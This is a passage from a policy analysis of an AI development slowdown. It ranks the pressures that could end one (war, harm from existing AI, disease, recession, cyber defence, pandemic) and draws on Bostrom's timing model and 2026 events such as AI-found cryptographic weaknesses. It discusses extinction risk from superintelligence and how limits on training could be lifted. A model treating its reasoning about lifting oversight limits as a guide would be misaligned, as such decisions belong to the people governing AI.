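which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would justify a risk of no more than 33%.

A slowdown can be temporary, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research lowers the risk over time. In most of his cases, the best delay is no more than a few years. It is longer when the risk starts high and falls moderately or slowly. He expects safety research to go fastest once the dangerous system exists and researchers can study it, so he often favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full use.

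A simplified version of his model shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *P* be the current risk that superintelligence kills everyone, *d* the share of people who die in a year of waiting, and *f* the amount by which that year's safety research lowers *P*. Waiting another year saves lives on balance when

*f* > *d* × (1 − *P*)

If people have 40 years left to live, *d* is 2.5%. With a risk of 20%, the year's research would have to lower that risk by more than 2 percentage points. But most people alive are far from death, and 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. That figure is better for a short delay, and it lowers the threshold to 0.6 points.

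If a year of research cut the risk from 20% to 18%, it would save about 166 million lives on average and lose about 50 million. The second figure assumes that a successful superintelligence would have prevented every death that year, which strongly favors the case for speed. The 2-point reduction is invented, because nobody has measured how fast safety research lowers the risk. If Amodei is right that a year or two could reduce it greatly, the delay would be justified even on Bostrom's terms.

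In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. Häggström replies on the same terms. He is 58 and thinks AI may kill him before he reaches 65, so he finds the case for acceleration abhorrent under present conditions. If future generations also count, the case for waiting is much stronger, since extinction would prevent all of their lives. Bostrom said in a forum discussion of the paper that he would not argue that his narrower view was the correct one. But a reply in another exchange about the paper pointed out that governments usually take a still narrower view and care little even about living people in other countries.

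Governments may find Bostrom's argument persuasive even if philosophers do not, because he expects old, sick and poor people to gain the most from advanced AI arriving early, and old people vote in large numbers. But this need has no starting date, and needs that build slowly, such as the need to address antibiotic resistance, rarely open a policy window.

Researchers also have to test whatever AI discovers. Amodei says approval usually takes 7 to 8 years from the start of the regulatory process, and warns that a flood of AI-designed drugs would overload the system. Rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, is one of the most advanced examples. It gave promising results in a Phase 2a trial, an early test in a small number of patients, but a drug normally has to succeed in a larger trial before regulators approve it.

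If a slowdown delays the discovery of a cure by a year, patients will normally get it a year later, however long approval takes. The delay does much less harm when drugs are already queuing for trials, because the new drug would have had to wait anyway. If AI overloads the regulatory system, as Amodei fears, such queues will be common, and faster trials might then save more lives during a short slowdown than a better model would.

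An exemption for specialised biology AI would not satisfy someone who thinks that only superintelligence can defeat ageing, but it might weaken their case. Bostrom calculates that if medicine were about to cut the death rate from ageing by 90% within five years, people would lose less by waiting 50 years for safer AI than they would now by waiting 10. Many supporters of a slower pace also want less restraint than Bostrom's critics do. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, signed the July letter hoping for a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

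### Encryption and cyber defence

Cyber defence is the only need with direct evidence from 2026, and governments and companies have used it to argue both for speed and for restraint.

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. The newer "post-quantum" standards use different problems that should be too hard even for quantum computers. In July, researchers at Anthropic used one of the company's models to weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and to improve attacks on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither result affected any system in use.

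The next discoveries did concern systems in use. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and will not publish their methods. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat.

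The companies had told the American government first. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum encryption immediately. It said the discoveries added to the existing threat from quantum computers, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Anthropic and seven other technology companies supported the call in a *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had previously planned.

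The NSA had also been asking AI companies for restraint. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the code-breaking work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether every company complied, but a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused, Anthropic in October and Google in November.

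The case for speed is that the weaknesses existed before AI found them, and other countries' laboratories may find them too. Finding them early gives defenders time to change systems. After the July results, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world is just now choosing its new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). If a post-quantum method has a flaw like HAWK's, it is much better to learn that before banks and hospitals have adopted it.

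Restraint makes sense because thieves can also use each new method of attack until everyone has switched to quantum-resistant encryption. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop customers from using their models to develop new attacks.

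These arguments conflict less than they seem to. Defenders need to replace the old encryption, which mostly means updating software and equipment and doesn't require a better way to break it. They also need strong models to test the replacement. A government could pause the search for attacks on old systems while a small, trusted group tests the new ones. According to Reuters, the NSA is considering a similar approach that would include security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography at AI companies and a first look at any important findings.

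It is unclear whether these rules would be compulsory or who would enforce them. The American government tried to control encryption software in the 1990s and failed. Altman accepts the government's authority this time and says that encryption is a special case. He might not accept its authority to limit all frontier research.

Defence against ordinary hacking raises the same questions on a larger scale. In August OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on places such as hospitals and water plants, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and some of them sell the AI that defenders would buy.

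Companies already make exemptions for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities at first to trusted testers. This gives defenders a head start without a new training run. Hospitals would still have to install the security fixes, and many lack the staff to do it. A more capable model might find flaws faster than hospitals could fix them.

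### A recession, a debt crisis or a market fall

A fall in AI share prices can create pressure to speed up AI while removing the money to do so. Reuters reported in November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* warned that month that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one part could easily spread. If large borrowers were close to default, a government might loosen limits on AI to protect the borrowers' expected profits and the banks and pension funds that had lent to them.

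The loss of money could have a greater effect. If frightened lenders halved those bond sales, the missing $150 billion would be enough to build nearly four one-gigawatt data centres, at the round figure of $40 billion each used earlier. In the 1980s falling oil prices drove most private sponsors away from synthetic fuel while the government was still offering support. A government that wanted to use AI to end a recession might have to pay for the computing power as well as lift the restriction.

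The sell-off of late 2026 provides only slight evidence, but it does not suggest a rush to loosen limits. Anthropic delayed its next model on 30 November, after two months of falling chip shares, and the White House announced its deadlines for auditors and safety teams three days later. Reuters reported that some investors feared the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction, so the sell-off was partly a reaction to politics. The fall was also too recent to have hurt employment much, and a long recession would test governments harder.

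Lifting a limit on training would be a slow remedy for a recession. To produce more with AI, a company has to change how its staff work, and many companies have not yet done so with existing models. They would gain more from using those models than from getting a better one a year later. This is conjecture, and it would be wrong if the next models could run whole businesses with little help.

An exemption for economic growth would hardly work, because that purpose is too broad to define. A government that exempted anything good for the economy would end the slowdown.

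A recession could also lead to tighter limits on AI if people blamed it for losing their jobs. Amodei wants governments to gain time by slowing job losses, for example with tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. Bostrom raises the possibility that a pause could itself cause a recession. In that case, the slowdown would have helped create the need that ended it.

### War or a rival's lead

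War or a rival's sudden lead would be the hardest need to resist. If the American government learned that China had a far more capable model, existing American models would no longer be enough, and a president could probably remove a national limit within days. Rivalry ended the moratorium on nuclear tests in this way in 1961. A better model might take months to train, but neither side could be sure of finishing first, so the long wait would be a reason to start at once. An exemption for the armed forces would not contain the problem, because the rival would fear military AI most. Bostrom warns that such an exemption could also move development into secret programmes with less oversight and perhaps weaker safety work. However, a government that feared theft might restrict its own companies first, as the NSA did with cryptography. Fears of a rival's lead have also often turned out to be exaggerated.

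### Harm from AI that is already in use

During a slowdown, people would still have the AI models they had already downloaded. Criminals could use one to attack hospitals or design a dangerous virus, and AI companies might then argue that only a stronger model could contain the damage. Bostrom lists this problem among the ways a pause could backfire, because the world would spend longer facing the dangers of existing AI without better AI to help.

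This argument is strongest when the limits don't apply to every developer. Models that anyone can download are some months behind the best private ones. If the gap were eight months and a halt covered only American companies, defenders who use the best private models would lose their advantage over those eight months as developers elsewhere caught up. If the halt covered every country, the gap could remain. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, already sees only a narrow window for defenders to prepare for downloadable models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos.

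Defenders may not need a more capable model even if they lose their lead over attackers. They can examine their own software before anyone attacks it, and large companies can afford to run many more copies of a model than most criminals can. If the threat were a virus, a response developed with a better model would still face the same testing delays as in any other pandemic. There is no public case yet in which a stronger model was shown to be the only remedy for harm from a weaker one.

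The type of limit matters more here than for any other need. A developer that has finished a model but not released it could give it to defenders within days. The models that found the encryption weaknesses had been finished but not released. Training a new model would take months, and a fast-moving attack might be over by then. A slowdown that restricted release but allowed training would be much easier to suspend in an emergency than a halt on training.

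### Shocks that would tighten a slowdown

So far the shocks of 2026 have mostly added to the case for restraint. The attack on Hugging Face in July led Amodei to call for slower progress. Senator Bernie Sanders went further in August, asking Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to stop developing AI. According to Mowshowitz, Sanders cited both the attack and the news that week that AI had created new viruses for the first time. He reminded the companies that each had promised to stop in some circumstances, and said the Senate would act if they didn't. Congress has not passed a law requiring them to stop.

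The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that the danger had become so great that a laboratory should stop work on more capable models even if its rivals continued. Mowshowitz was not convinced, but said he had become much less sure within two weeks.

A worse accident would probably have a larger effect. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and the companies say the encryption weaknesses have done no immediate harm to the public. If an AI system cut off a city's water or helped someone start an epidemic, the weight of the objections (*W*) could rise as it did after Chernobyl and Fukushima.

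The same event could also increase the need for AI. If AI had helped design a virus, some people would want to ban the models involved, and others would want better ones to find a treatment. Governments could do both by restricting general access while exempting medical researchers. The NSA made a similar choice when it asked for a pause in code-breaking and a faster switch to new codes.

Governments can also tighten limits without the public knowing. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after the NSA examined them. He likens this to a secret regulatory regime. Officials could end such a restriction just as quietly, and outsiders could not check whether the reason was that the danger had fallen or that something else had become more urgent.

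Bostrom thinks people would take later warnings about AI less seriously if experts demanded a pause, governments ignored them and no disaster followed. A pause that came too early and seemed pointless could have the same effect.

### Ranking the needs

The ranking below starts with the needs most likely to end a binding limit on training. It is a judgement based on the five questions, and only the entries on encryption and vaccine trials rest on much direct evidence.

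| Need | Sudden? | More capable model needed? | Delivery time | Who could lift the limit? | Exemption enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. War or a rival's lead | Yes | Yes, if the rival is ahead | Months | The government that fears the rival | No |
| 2. Harm from AI already in use | Yes | Possibly | Days for a finished model, months for a new one | Governments, or a company for its own model | Probably |
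| 3. Disease and ageing | No | For the largest gains | Years | Legislatures or the members of a treaty | Partly |
| 4. Recession | Often | Probably not | Years | Governments, if someone pays | No |
| 5. Cyber defence | Yes | Mostly not | Months, largely for repairs | Companies and security agencies | Yes |
| 6. Pandemic | Yes | Probably not | About a year for a vaccine | Governments | Yes |

War or a rival's lead ranks first because it is the only need that meets three conditions: a more capable model may be essential, one government can act alone, and an exemption would not help. Harm from existing AI could be just as sudden, but a government could often respond by giving defenders a model that is already finished. Disease and ageing would do little to end a slowdown of a year or two. If a halt lasted for decades, tens of millions of deaths each year would strengthen the case against it,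 and disease and ageing might then rank first.

A recession ranks below that because it creates pressure but also removes money. Cyber defence and pandemics rank last because exemptions suit them well, although either would give opponents of a slowdown an excellent pretext. An American president could probably lift a purely national limit on a pretext as easily as for a good reason. But under the draft treaty, China would have to agree, and it might have no interest in solving an American emergency.

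AI also differs from a closed reactor or an undeveloped vaccine because existing models stay in use during a slowdown. A closed reactor produces no electricity, so in a shortage all the electricity it could produce is valuable. A new need strengthens the case for resuming AI development only to the extent that the next model would meet it better than current ones do. This reduces the pressure to resume for most of the needs in the table.

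AI development could resume quickly, however. The Palisades reactor will have taken more than three years to restart, and a new reactor often takes ten to build. A company that still had its chips and staff might train a new model in six months. By the earlier formula, if the need halves every three years, the initial shock must be ten times the gap to justify a new reactor, but only 12% larger than the gap to justify a new model. An emergency too short to justify building a reactor could therefore still justify a training run.

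A long halt would reduce this speed as engineers moved to other work, much as EDF lost experienced reactor builders. The draft treaty would slow a restart further by putting chips in monitored facilities and banning research into more efficient training. If governments paused only training runs, chips and training methods would keep improving. Bostrom warns that the first models after such a pause could be a large and dangerous jump from the last ones before it.
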